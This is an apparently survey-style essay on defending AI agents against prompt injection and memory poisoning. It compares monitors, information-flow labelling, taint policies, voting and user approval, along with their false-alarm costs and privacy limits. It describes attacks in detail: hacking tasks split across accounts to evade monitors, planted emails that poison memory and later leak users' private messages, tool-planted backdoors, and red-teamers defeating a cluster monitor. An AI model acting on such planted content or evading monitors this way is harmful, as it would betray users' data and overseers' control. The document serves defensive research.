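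Tests should therefore measure both whether and when a monitor raises an alarm. Wang and colleagues did this for their monitor, which keeps separate security notes. With hostile users, its first alarm came on average 0.06 turns before the agent proposed the malicious action, and most alarms came at that turn or right next to it. But early alarms offset late ones in an average, and an alarm one turn after a payment is too late to stop it. The share of attacks caught before the harmful action would be more informative.

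### Twenty hostile sessions in a million

Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, of which 20 are hostile. Its monitor detects 90% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, so each day it raises 18 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

In general, if π is the share of sessions that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

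π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

In this example, about 0.18% of alarms, or one in 557, would be real. If each alarm took a person ten minutes to check, the provider would need about 210 people working eight-hour days, and nearly all of them would find nothing.

A higher detection rate would hardly change this. Even if the monitor caught all 20 hostile sessions, only 0.2% of its alarms would be real. The false-positive rate matters far more because it applies to nearly all the traffic. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only one harmless session in about 55,600. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 167,000 harmless test sessions with no false alarms, whereas CSTM-Bench has 28 harmless scenarios.

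A cheaper remedy is to run a second, slower check on the flagged sessions. If it kept 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 16 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which a small team could handle. These numbers assume the two checks make mistakes independently. Two similar models reading the same text probably don't, so the second check works best if it has evidence the first one lacked.

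The tolerable number of false alarms also depends on what happens after an alarm. Ten thousand a day may be acceptable if each causes only a short delay, but not if each suspends an account. Asking the user to confirm is less disruptive than suspending an account, but every unnecessary request adds to approval fatigue.

### A monitor that compares accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) present the most developed design of this kind in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They built it to catch dishonest customers like the attacker behind the 2025 espionage campaign. They tested it against a customer who splits a forbidden hacking task among several accounts so that each account's part looks harmless.

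For each new request, the monitor goes through five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and its session so far, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centres of its existing clusters, which are groups of similar activity from all accounts. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
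4. The cluster stores its most suspicious entries, without duplicates. Several moderate scores can together pass a threshold that none of them would pass alone.
5. If the cluster passes its threshold, or the request itself looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the request beside the cluster's most suspicious earlier entries and allows or refuses it.

Most requests never reach the fifth step. In the tests, the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, gave both the first score and the final judgement. The improvement over the standard monitor therefore came from examining related activity together rather than from a more capable model.

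Each request needs a fixed amount of computation for the standard monitor. It also has to be compared with every cluster centre and the results sorted, which takes an amount of computation that grows slightly faster than the number of clusters. A few requests then go to a final review. With this design, about 99% of requests took hardly longer than with the standard monitor alone, and the slowest 1% had to wait for the review. Comparing each request with every earlier transcript would take more and more computation as traffic accumulated, and rebuilding all the clusters each time would take even more.

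Brown and colleagues mixed 50 attack tasks into recordings of ordinary coding and web agents, with either 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as hostile ones. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per hostile one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
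| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Brown and colleagues say that the advantage over the standard monitor narrows as harmless traffic grows. The catch rates in the table don't show this clearly, since the gap is 6 to 12 percentage points at 10 times the traffic and about 11 at 100 times, measured at different false-positive rates. But catching a given share of attacks does mean refusing something in a larger share of harmless conversations as traffic grows. For catching about 85% of attacks, that share rose from roughly 3% at 10 times the traffic to 4.3% at 100 times.

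At 100 times the traffic, the new monitor also did better on TTD₉₉, one of the paper's measures of how many hostile steps pass before detection. It scored 25.4 steps against 37.2 for the standard monitor, an improvement of about 30%. Part of that improvement may come from catching more attacks rather than catching them sooner, because Brown and colleagues count an undetected attack at its full length. In this comparison, the new monitor caught 85.0% of attacks and the standard one 68.3%.

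The example above has 50,000 harmless sessions for each hostile one, which is 500 times the larger ratio in these tests. Even if the false-positive rate stayed at 1.47%, a provider with a million conversations a day would refuse something in about 14,700 harmless ones. The rate already includes the final review, so these would be actual refusals. The harmless traffic in the tests was also fairly easy to tell apart from hacking. A real provider has customers who test their own systems for weaknesses, which looks much more like an attack than booking a flight does. The reviewing model's instructions include a warning that the policy may block legitimate defensive work.

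Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that related activity could be split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues redesigned the monitor to consult several related clusters at once and show the reviewer only the most suspicious entries. They say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and partly complete a task.

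The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary attempts to talk a model into forbidden tasks, because the testers kept reusing variants of the same attempt in new sessions and under new accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as a single conversation grew longer.

### What carries over to planted content

Brown and colleagues didn't test their design on planted emails or poisoned memories. Among such attacks, it should work best against those that send similar text to many people. If the monitor embedded incoming emails and new memories as well as requests, a thousand copies of the false invoice preference would form a cluster, even if their wording varied slightly. The "Summarize with AI" prompts that Microsoft found would be a good test case, since many companies used variants of the same idea.

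An attack on a single user is harder to detect because the method links texts by similarity. The false invoice email would probably join a cluster of legitimate invoice emails. The later request to bill a client might join the same cluster, but so would every other customer's request to bill a client. The monitor needs to detect that one text caused the other, which a provenance label like those *AgentLoupe* attaches would show directly.

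The design also requires several entries in a cluster to have raised scores before the cluster passes its threshold, but the note about invoices may not have a raised score. Hu and Wang's limit therefore applies to the first step, although the final reviewer could avoid it if some other signal brought the right texts together.

It is also hard to decide how long the monitor should keep entries. A hacking campaign produces many related requests while it is under way, but a planted memory may produce no activity for months. If the monitor discards old entries to limit false alarms, it may discard the email before the agent uses the memory.

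The provider's response would also have to depend on who owns the accounts in the suspicious cluster. When a customer splits up a hacking task, the accounts belong to the attacker, and the provider can refuse to serve them. But when the cluster consists of poisoned memories, the accounts belong to victims, so the provider should isolate the memory and tell the user where it came from, while the agent carries on with its other work.

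Linking accounts is uncertain. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that a monitor of many sessions works only as well as it can identify which activity belongs together. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) treats linking as a separate problem, which is to group sessions from independent agents by the campaign behind them without knowing the attacker's identity.

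### Four other signals

A monitor can also look for signs other than similar text. Researchers have tested four, and each works under different conditions.

| Signal | Detection | Harm to ordinary use | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of tool calls (Leong) | 98% of successful attacks | False alarms in 24.7–57.6% of harmless runs | Memory reads that appear in the log as tool calls |
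| Separate safety memory (Wang and colleagues) | Attack success down from 100% to 8.3% with hostile users | 5.6% of harmless tasks lost | A check before every action |
| Early warning from partial runs (Fernandez Arias and colleagues) | 99.5% of successful attacks | False alarms in 1.1% of runs with no planted text | A controlled step after the run |
| Operating-system traces (King and colleagues) | AUROC up to 0.922 on unfamiliar kinds of attack | No single false-positive rate reported | One isolated container for each session |

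**Tool-call order.** Leong's signal is a memory read followed by an outgoing message, which is also common in honest work. If its customers' sessions resembled the test tasks, the provider with a million sessions a day would get about 247,000 false alarms for its 20 real ones, even at the lowest of the false-positive rates. An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first-stage filter, but Leong has withdrawn that recommendation.

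The signal also depends on an architecture that logs memory reads as tool calls. Even then, a detector trained on the signal can fail if the memory tool has a different name from the one in the training data. Leong's classifier missed all 51 successful attacks when the agents searched their memory with such a tool. It caught 46 of them once Leong specified that the two tools did the same job.

**A separate safety memory.** The monitor that Wang and colleagues built depends the least of the four on how the agent stores its memory, because it only needs to see actions, tool results and user messages, and to be able to block an action. It used about 7,000 extra tokens per task, compared with 12,900 for a trained judge that reread the raw history. It ran on a small local model with about 4 billion parameters, so its tokens cost less than the agent's.

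It did need training. The untrained version stopped every attack with a hostile user only because it rejected everything, including all the harmless tasks. After training, the agent completed 94.4% of the harmless tasks. The published split between training and test data leaves only 18 harmless tasks for the test, so the agent failed to complete one. Eighteen tasks are too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 10%, let alone to establish a rate of one in 55,600.

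Attackers can also exploit the notes. When a simulated hostile user could read them after each refusal, the attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. The successful attacks relied on false explanations that nothing in the session could contradict. A record from outside the session, such as the mail service's list of senders, might have contradicted some of them. The longest test had 24 turns in one session with one agent, so the results don't show whether the notes would still be useful after a month.

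**Early warning from partial runs.** *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which several tools each plant a piece of a hidden program and a separate step assembles them after the agents have finished. The dataset contains 2,082 runs from five models. A simple classifier that read each run as it unfolded flagged 99.5% of the 428 successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps still to go.

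The 1.1% in the table is a better guide to how often the classifier would disturb honest work than the 27.6% alarm rate across all runs labelled safe. The researchers labelled a run safe whenever the attack failed, even if tools had planted pieces of the attack in it. From the published counts, about 444 of the roughly 456 false alarms were in such runs, and most operators would want to know about those runs. At 1.1%, the classifier would still raise about 11,000 false alarms a day in the example above.

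The experiment supports reading whole histories less strongly than the 99.5% suggests. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, a detector that read only the latest tool result caught every attack, because the planted text stood out from normal output. When the researchers made the text less conspicuous, that detector caught 77.8% of attacks, while the one that read the run so far caught 65.2%. The history helped only after they also withheld the length of the text from both detectors, when the detector with the history caught 44.4% and the other caught 30.4%.

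The result has two limits. The warning comes in time only because the pieces of the attack do nothing until after the run, at a step the operator controls. If an agent sends an email halfway through the run, there is no such step at which to stop it. The classifier also depended on what ordinary output looks like. When it was trained on one set of tools and tested on another, it caught essentially no attacks at its usual threshold in one of the two directions, although it still tended to rank attacks above safe runs.

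**Operating-system traces.** An agent's transcript shows what its tools reported, which may differ from what they did. A tampered tool can return the right answer while copying a password file. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded the transcript and tool descriptions for 4,047 sessions, along with the requests that programs made to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. They then tested ten detectors, including on kinds of attack absent from the training data.

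Transcripts and operating-system traces complement each other. For attacks that quietly leaked data through log files, the detectors had an average AUROC of 0.586 with the transcript and 0.976 with the trace. For attacks that planted false references in retrieved documents, the transcript was better, at 0.906 against 0.703. On unfamiliar attacks, combining the two raised the AUROC of XGBoost, a standard classifier, from 0.750 with the trace alone to 0.850. A false invoice preference would probably leave little evidence in the trace, because emailing an invoice produces the same operating-system activity whoever receives a copy.

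King and colleagues ran every session in its own container, a sealed-off environment, so that each recorded event belonged to a known session. They say their method doesn't yet cover agents built into desktop applications or agents that run continuously. Many personal assistants are one or the other. The detectors also learned patterns specific to the agent software. One detector's AUROC fell to 0.662 on a different agent program, mainly because it relied on temporary files that the original program always wrote. Three others still did well on the new program.

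The corpus includes poisoned memory files that an agent reads in a new session, but each detector judges one completed session at a time. King and colleagues leave both cross-session evidence and blocking for later work. Their traces could give a monitor of many sessions good records, and labels on files could link those records, but nobody has reported testing the two together.

### Whose messages does the monitor keep?

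In the clusters that Brown and colleagues use, the reviewing model reads excerpts from different customers' sessions side by side. A monitor for planted content would also have to store the emails, documents and chat messages that agents read. Many of the people who wrote them have no relationship with the provider and don't know that an agent processed their words.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to such records whenever they relate to identifiable people. Recital 49 recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, which can justify monitoring that is strictly necessary and proportionate. Under Article 5, an operator must collect data for a specified purpose, keep no more than that purpose requires, and store it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the data remains personal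 for an operator that can reverse the codes.

The regulation doesn't set a fixed retention period, so the operator has to choose one and justify it. Delayed attacks make this choice difficult because a monitor that deletes its records after 30 days can't connect an email to an invoice sent 31 days later. Keeping all records for a year would catch more attacks, but it would be harder to justify and would create a large store of private messages that someone could steal.

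One possible compromise is to keep different records for different periods. The full text of an email could expire quickly, while a short provenance label (the sender, the date and the session that saved the note) could last as long as the note itself. A later check could then use the label to see that the note came from a stranger. However, an investigator could not reread the expired email, and the label would still be personal data.

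The EU's AI Act, by contrast, will require some companies to keep logs. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, companies that use such systems, including some used in hiring or lending, will have to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, including data protection law, provides otherwise. This duty usually wouldn't cover an ordinary email assistant.

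Contracts can limit data retention more strictly than the law does. A provider that has promised zero data retention, as OpenAI does for some Codex customers, can't keep those customers' sessions for later comparison. The customer could instead run the monitor on its own systems, where it already stores the email. That could work for detecting an attack on a single company, because the company would hold all the evidence, but it would not reveal that the same attacker had written to a hundred other companies.

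Sharing a reduced form of the evidence could recover some of that wider view. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* mentions a system called BinaryShield that lets separate AI services exchange privacy-preserving fingerprints of injected prompts instead of the prompts themselves. It shares fingerprints only of prompts that a service has already flagged, so it can warn other services about a known attack but can't combine weak suspicions about an unknown one.

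## Can harm be prevented without recognising the attack?

The program that runs an agent can limit what outside content can cause the agent to do, regardless of the content's wording. For instance, it can stop the agent from sending anything after reading a stranger's email, unless the user approves. Such a rule applies equally to legitimate and malicious emails, so an attacker gains nothing by making an email look harmless. It also blocks a good deal of legitimate work, and much of the research on these designs is about blocking less of it.

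The general method is information-flow control, which labels data by origin or secrecy and restricts which actions labelled data may influence.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, uses two language models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. This program fixes which tools the agent will call and how results pass between them. An interpreter runs the program. When a step involves reading an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model, which can return a value such as a date but can't give the planning model instructions.

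Suppose the user asks for a summary of new mail, and the false email about invoices is among the new messages. The plan is to read the mail, summarise it and show the summary. It has no step that sends an email or saves a preference, and the attacker can't add one because the planning model finished the plan before the agent opened the mail.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that this protects the sequence of steps but not the values used in them. If the user asks the agent to pay this morning's invoice, the plan rightly includes a payment, but the quarantined model may take the account number from the attacker's email. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call and its tags to a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call. A policy for payments could require the account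 number to come from the user's saved payees.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a security guarantee for AI agents written in a formal language. Changing data labelled untrusted can't change any value that the program's checks classify as trusted. The guarantee holds however an attack is worded, but only if the labels are right. If a developer marks all incoming mail as trusted, the guarantee offers no protection against malicious emails.

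### Letting the agent look

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. An agent asked to do whatever is on today's to-do list has to read the list first. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that can handle such tasks. FIDES puts untrusted tool results into variables that the planning model can't see. The agent can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it in a fixed format. The agent can also open the variable, but its later actions are then restricted.

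FIDES combines labels by a fixed rule. If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, its label is

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

where ⊔ gives a label at least as restrictive as both. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted data together is untrusted. For secrecy, the label can be the set of people allowed to read the data, and ⊔ keeps only those on both lists. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a summary of the two. The model's context also has a label. Once the agent opens an untrusted email, its context is untrusted, and so is every tool call it then proposes.

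*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies that cover most practical cases. One allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the agent chose it in a trusted context. The other allows the agent to send data only to people already allowed to read it. Under the second policy, an agent that has read a stranger's email can still send a report to a colleague who has access to the report.

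FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. Practical attacks succeeded when the policy checks were switched off, so hiding text in variables is not enough by itself. FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, a reasoning model.

The comparison with unrestricted agents is less favourable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's cost in completed tasks comparatively modest, but Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from designs of this type at up to 30% on AgentDojo. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair. In practice, many unrestricted agents need a person to approve their consequential actions, and the benchmark treats those approvals as free. Kolluri and colleagues count them. If *v*(*τ*) is the number of tool calls in a run *τ* that the policy can't clear,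 then for *n* tasks

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*(*τ*) ≤ *k*) / *n*

Earlier studies compared a restricted agent with no approvals (*k* = 0) to an unrestricted one (*k* = ∞). Kolluri and colleagues found that even basic information-flow control could cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their own agent, Prudentia, has access to the labels and policies when it plans. Without any approvals, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

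### Carrying the label into the next session

According to *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), FIDES erases its labels when a run ends, so a saved note such as the false invoice preference would come back unlabelled in a later session.

To prevent this, the program has to label each note when the agent writes it. For a summary, the safe choice is to combine the labels of everything the summarising model read, including any old memories in the prompt. The program keeps the label out of the model's reach and applies it again when a later session retrieves the note. If *s* is the current session's label and *m* is a note, the two rules are

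ℓ(*m*) = *s* when the agent writes *m*

*s* becomes *s* ⊔ ℓ(*m*) when the agent retrieves *m*

Files, calendars and databases need the same treatment.

### An email assistant with four kinds of memory

*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) tested rules like these against a delayed attack on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends the user one email. When the user asks about the inbox, the assistant reads the email, and the email's content ends up in memory. Nothing happens until the user mentions finances, health, legal matters, taxes or identity documents. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker.

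The assistant used one of four kinds of memory at a time:

- a list of notes that the assistant edits itself and that appears in every prompt
- Mem0, one of the systems in *MemoryDojo*, with a search that returns the ten most relevant facts
- an archive of conversation fragments, from which a search returns the eight most relevant
- the conversation history itself, which stays in the prompt until it no longer fits

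The researchers adapted the attack to each topic, memory type and defence, then measured it on four new cases per topic, so each success rate comes from 20 tests. After 100 harmless sessions and with no defence in place, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85% of tests with the list, 80% with Mem0, 85% with the archive and 100% with the full history. Against GPT-5 mini, the rates were 15%, 85%, 80% and 60%, in the same order. The paper's headline range of 85–100% uses only each model's highest rate.

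The success rate did not fall steadily as the number of harmless sessions grew to 100, but the order of the sessions mattered a good deal. When Das and colleagues shuffled them 20 times, the attack on the full-history memory always succeeded in 14 of the orders and succeeded much less often in the other six. This doesn't contradict *MemoryDojo*, where history from before the attack completely protected one memory system, because Das and colleagues added the harmless sessions after the attack.

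The test favours the attacker in some ways. The attacker knows the assistant's standing instructions and how its memory works. In the published example, the user also asks the assistant to print unread emails word for word, which helps the attacker's text reach memory intact.

### Four defences and what they cost

Das and colleagues tried four defences. The simplest stores only what the user typed and discards the assistant's replies. Another stops all memory writes for the rest of a session once the assistant has read the inbox. A third cuts every stored item to 80 characters, which leaves little room for an attack. The strictest, which they call the provable policy, labels memories and blocks outgoing email in any session that has involved untrusted content.

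To measure how much the defences hinder ordinary work, the researchers ran seven types of everyday task with no attack present. The ranges below cover the memory types each defence applies to.

| Defence | Attack success, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tasks completed, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 15–85% | 74–99% | 62–99% |
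| Store only the user's messages | 5–10% | 0% | 75–89% | 69–84% |
| No writing after reading the inbox | 0–5% | 0% | 54–71% | 51–72% |
| 80 characters per item | 20–85% | 0–15% | 59–89% | 53–88% |
| Provable policy | 0% | 0% | 51–71% | 40–71% |

Storing only the user's messages preserves most abilities but makes the assistant forget its own advice. With the archive, Gemini's recall of its earlier suggestions fell from 95% to 25%, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 100% to 0%. This defence doesn't apply to the list, because the assistant selects what to store there. Blocking memory writes after the inbox is open doesn't remove those suggestions, but the assistant then forgets almost everything from sessions in which it read mail.

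The character limit is the least reliable defence. The attack on Gemini's list succeeded 85% of the time with or without the limit, because a short enough attack fits within it.

The two defences that keep email out of memory should stop the attack completely, but they failed a few times with Gemini. The assistant may have read the attacker's email again, since it was still in the inbox. Even with no memory, Gemini leaked the user's message in one test of 20.

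Each rate comes from only 20 tests, so the true rate could be as high as about 14% even where the measured rate is 0%. The provable policy's 0% is better supported because it also follows from a proof.

### Why the strictest policy reaches zero

The provable policy has four rules:

1. A session becomes tainted when the assistant reads or searches the inbox, or retrieves a tainted memory.
2. It stays tainted until it ends.
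3. Every new memory gets the current label of the session in which the assistant writes it.
4. In a tainted session, the program blocks sending, replying and forwarding.

The attacker can plant the attack only if the assistant reads their email, which taints the session and any memory the assistant then writes. The attack can be carried out later only if the assistant retrieves that memory, which taints the later session too. The program then blocks the outgoing email, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model, because the model doesn't control the block.

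The proof covers only the tools on the list of outgoing actions. If a developer forgot to list another route, such as the automatic image loading that leaked data from ChatGPT, the assistant could still leak data through it even though the proof was valid.

The policy prevents some ordinary tasks. If the assistant opens a meeting invitation and the user dictates a reply accepting the time, the policy blocks the reply because the assistant has read the inbox, even though the user supplied every word. Success on tasks of this kind fell from 100% to 0% with every memory type. The assistant also could no longer send emails using information it had saved while reading mail.

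The policy may reduce task success by more than was measured. Das and colleagues expected it to block another type of task, in which the assistant answers an email using facts from earlier sessions, but success on these tasks didn't change with any of the four memory types. If the policy had blocked them, Gemini's average with the archive would have been about 56% instead of 71%.

Taint can also build up over time. If a tenth of an assistant's memories are tainted and it retrieves eight at random, the chance that at least one is tainted is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If three tenths are tainted, the chance is about 94%. A list of notes that appears in every prompt is worse, because a single tainted note blocks outgoing email in every later session until someone removes that note. An assistant whose main job is reading email could soon label nearly everything as untrusted.

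### Labelling parts instead of whole sessions

One reply to this objection is to label smaller pieces. Ouyang and Hou designed MemLineage so that an agent can keep using untrusted memories for answering questions but can't base sensitive actions on them. Each memory has a digital signature and a list of its parents, meaning the earlier entries that were in the prompt when the agent wrote it. Each parent *p* of a new entry *c* gets a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much it contributed. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and the new entry takes the worst level among its significant parents:

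trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }

Here *τ* is a threshold, not a trajectory. If every link in the chain from an untrusted source to a memory has a weight above *τ*, the memory is untrusted too, however many summaries lie between them. This follows by induction, because each link above the threshold passes the untrusted label to the next entry.

Before a sensitive action, MemLineage checks each argument separately. The recipient of a payment, for example, may have to come from a trusted bill or a new request by the user. A stranger's note can be in the same prompt as long as it doesn't supply the recipient. If the note does supply one, and it differs from the recipient on a trusted bill, the system can substitute the bill's recipient and make the payment. Ouyang and Hou constructed 13 actions that mixed trusted and untrusted information. A rule that treated the whole context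 as untrusted allowed none of them. With separate checks on each argument, the system completed nine and blocked the attacker's value in all 13.

In the main test, MemLineage stopped all three types of memory attack, whereas signatures alone stopped only one. A signature only proves who wrote an entry, so when an agent summarises a malicious document, the summary carries the agent's valid signature. But the main test is scripted and uses no live model, so it checks the logic of the design more than its performance in use. Ouyang and Hou also ran small tests with live models. One model carried out the attack in 5 of 20 undefended runs and in none of 20 with MemLineage, though the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

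The guarantee also depends on the weights. The main test gives every parent full weight, so the untrusted label always survives, but the system again marks too much as untrusted. If a model estimates the weights instead, the system marks less as untrusted, but the label can disappear. Suppose the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 30% less weight than the one before it. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would drop the label there.

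By default, MemLineage trusts a memory entry with no significant parents, so an entry loses its untrusted label if the link to its untrusted parent isn't recorded. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parents, but it would also stop the agent from acting on a reminder the user had saved personally.

Like AgentLoupe's file labels, these labels can be lost when the agent copies text into another company's database. The agent's program could treat everything it reads back from outside as untrusted, but that would include most of the user's own calendar. Someone also still has to assign the first label correctly, and the forged records described earlier make that harder.

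### False facts

Restricting an agent's actions doesn't prevent harm that can result from permitted actions. In the Northstar Travel example, the agent only writes an expense summary, and an accountant who trusts the summary pays the wrong company. FIDES could block a payment by the agent but not one by the accountant. A program could display the label beside the summary, but the accountant would have to notice the label and know what to check.

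*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) addresses false facts more directly. It first signs every memory written through the agent's normal process and ignores unsigned ones. This reduced the success rate of attacks that wrote straight to the memory database from 93–100% to 0%. Signing doesn't stop an outsider who emails the agent false information, because the agent signs whatever it saves from the email.

For signed entries, the design relies on voting. It retrieves the 20 most relevant memories, draws five at random and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times, and a judge model classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither. The system returns an answer with the most common verdict. If one of the 20 memories is false, each draw includes it with probability 5/20. If the attack needs at least three contaminated draws to win, its chance of success is at most

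P(*X* ≥ 3) = Σᵢ₌₃⁵ C(5, *i*) × 0.25ⁱ × 0.75⁵⁻ⁱ ≈ 10.4%

where *X* is the number of contaminated draws and C(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* draws out of five. The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials, within the bound. In a test where the agent itself saved the false fact after a conversation, the rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The bound rises quickly with the number of false memories, to 40.2% with two among the 20 and 68.4% with three. An attacker who can send many emails could push the bound higher unless something else limits what the agent saves. The proof also assumes that a malicious answer needs three votes, although two votes could tie for first place when there are three possible verdicts.

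The bigger difficulty is that the judge would need another way to tell correct answers from malicious ones in real use. The test questions concern an invented company's policies, and each comes with one answer of each kind. A company with a reliable record of the right answers could consult that record directly. Voting also takes ten model calls per question instead of one, and the agent answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly instead of 90%. In the same test, a simpler consistency check with no formal guarantee let through 3.8% of attacks, so the guarantee didn't come with better measured protection.

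### Isolation and the Rule of Two

Sharma describes shared memory stores in which one customer's conversation can affect the answers everyone else gets. Giving each customer a separate store would confine the damage from a poisoned memory to one person, though it wouldn't protect someone whose own inbox contained the attack.

Developers can also isolate an agent's tools from one another. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model to an untrusted user of a computer, and the program around it to the operating system that decides what the user may do. The four agents examined, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, all put trusted and untrusted text into the same context. The agents also ran their file-access checks with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming content, so an attacker who took over that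 code might be able to disable the checks. Pirch and colleagues think standard operating-system techniques could fix many of these weaknesses, but that some of what the agents can do is insecure by design.

The agents' setup files often include security advice for the model. Pirch and colleagues don't count this as enforcement, because text that the model reads later can override it.

In October 2025, Meta proposed a rule of thumb called the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should do no more than two of three things: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or another reliable check should validate its actions.

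An email assistant can do all three as soon as it opens the inbox. Memory makes the rule harder to apply. In the Trojan Hippo attack, the session that leaks the user's tax details has private data and can send email, but it seems to comply with the rule because the user hasn't asked the assistant to read anything from outside. A developer who applies the rule across sessions has to count any memory derived from outside content as untrusted input, which brings the rule close to Das and colleagues' provable policy.

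Having only two of the properties doesn't make an agent harmless either. An agent that reads web pages and posts in public could still spread an attacker's false claims, even if it has no private data.

### Asking the user

All these designs eventually encounter an action that the user wants but the rules would block. Most then ask the user for approval, which brings back the problem of approval fatigue. Defenders reply that a system with labels can ask less often, because it needs approval only for actions its policy can't clear.

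Prudentia goes further by letting the user endorse data instead of approving actions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list of ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. Approving each action would take ten decisions, but if the user endorses the email, the agent treats it as trusted and carries out all ten tasks after that one decision.

Approving the whole email at once saves time if all ten items are legitimate. If an attacker wrote one of them, a user who only skims the email authorises that item along with the rest. With separate approvals, the user would see the malicious item on its own, but among nine harmless requests. Kolluri and colleagues counted how often the user was interrupted, but they ran the tasks without attacks and assumed that a person would approve every request, so their measurements can't show which approach is safer.

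A program can also ask the user before it saves a memory. The user then judges one short sentence while the original email is still at hand. If the program asked only before acting on the memory weeks later, the user would see just a routine invoice with an extra recipient. But a memory system may write several notes per session, and users would soon tire of approving them all. Asking only about notes derived from outside content would reduce the number of requests. Few studies appear to have tested whether people would judge these requests more carefully than requests to approve actions.

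To guard against forged records, either kind of request should show the sender and destination from the mail service's own records. The program could also separate permission to remember from permission to act. A user might let the agent remember a supplier's new account number but not pay that account. When the next invoice arrived, the agent could mention the new number and show the email it came from, and the user could phone the supplier before paying.
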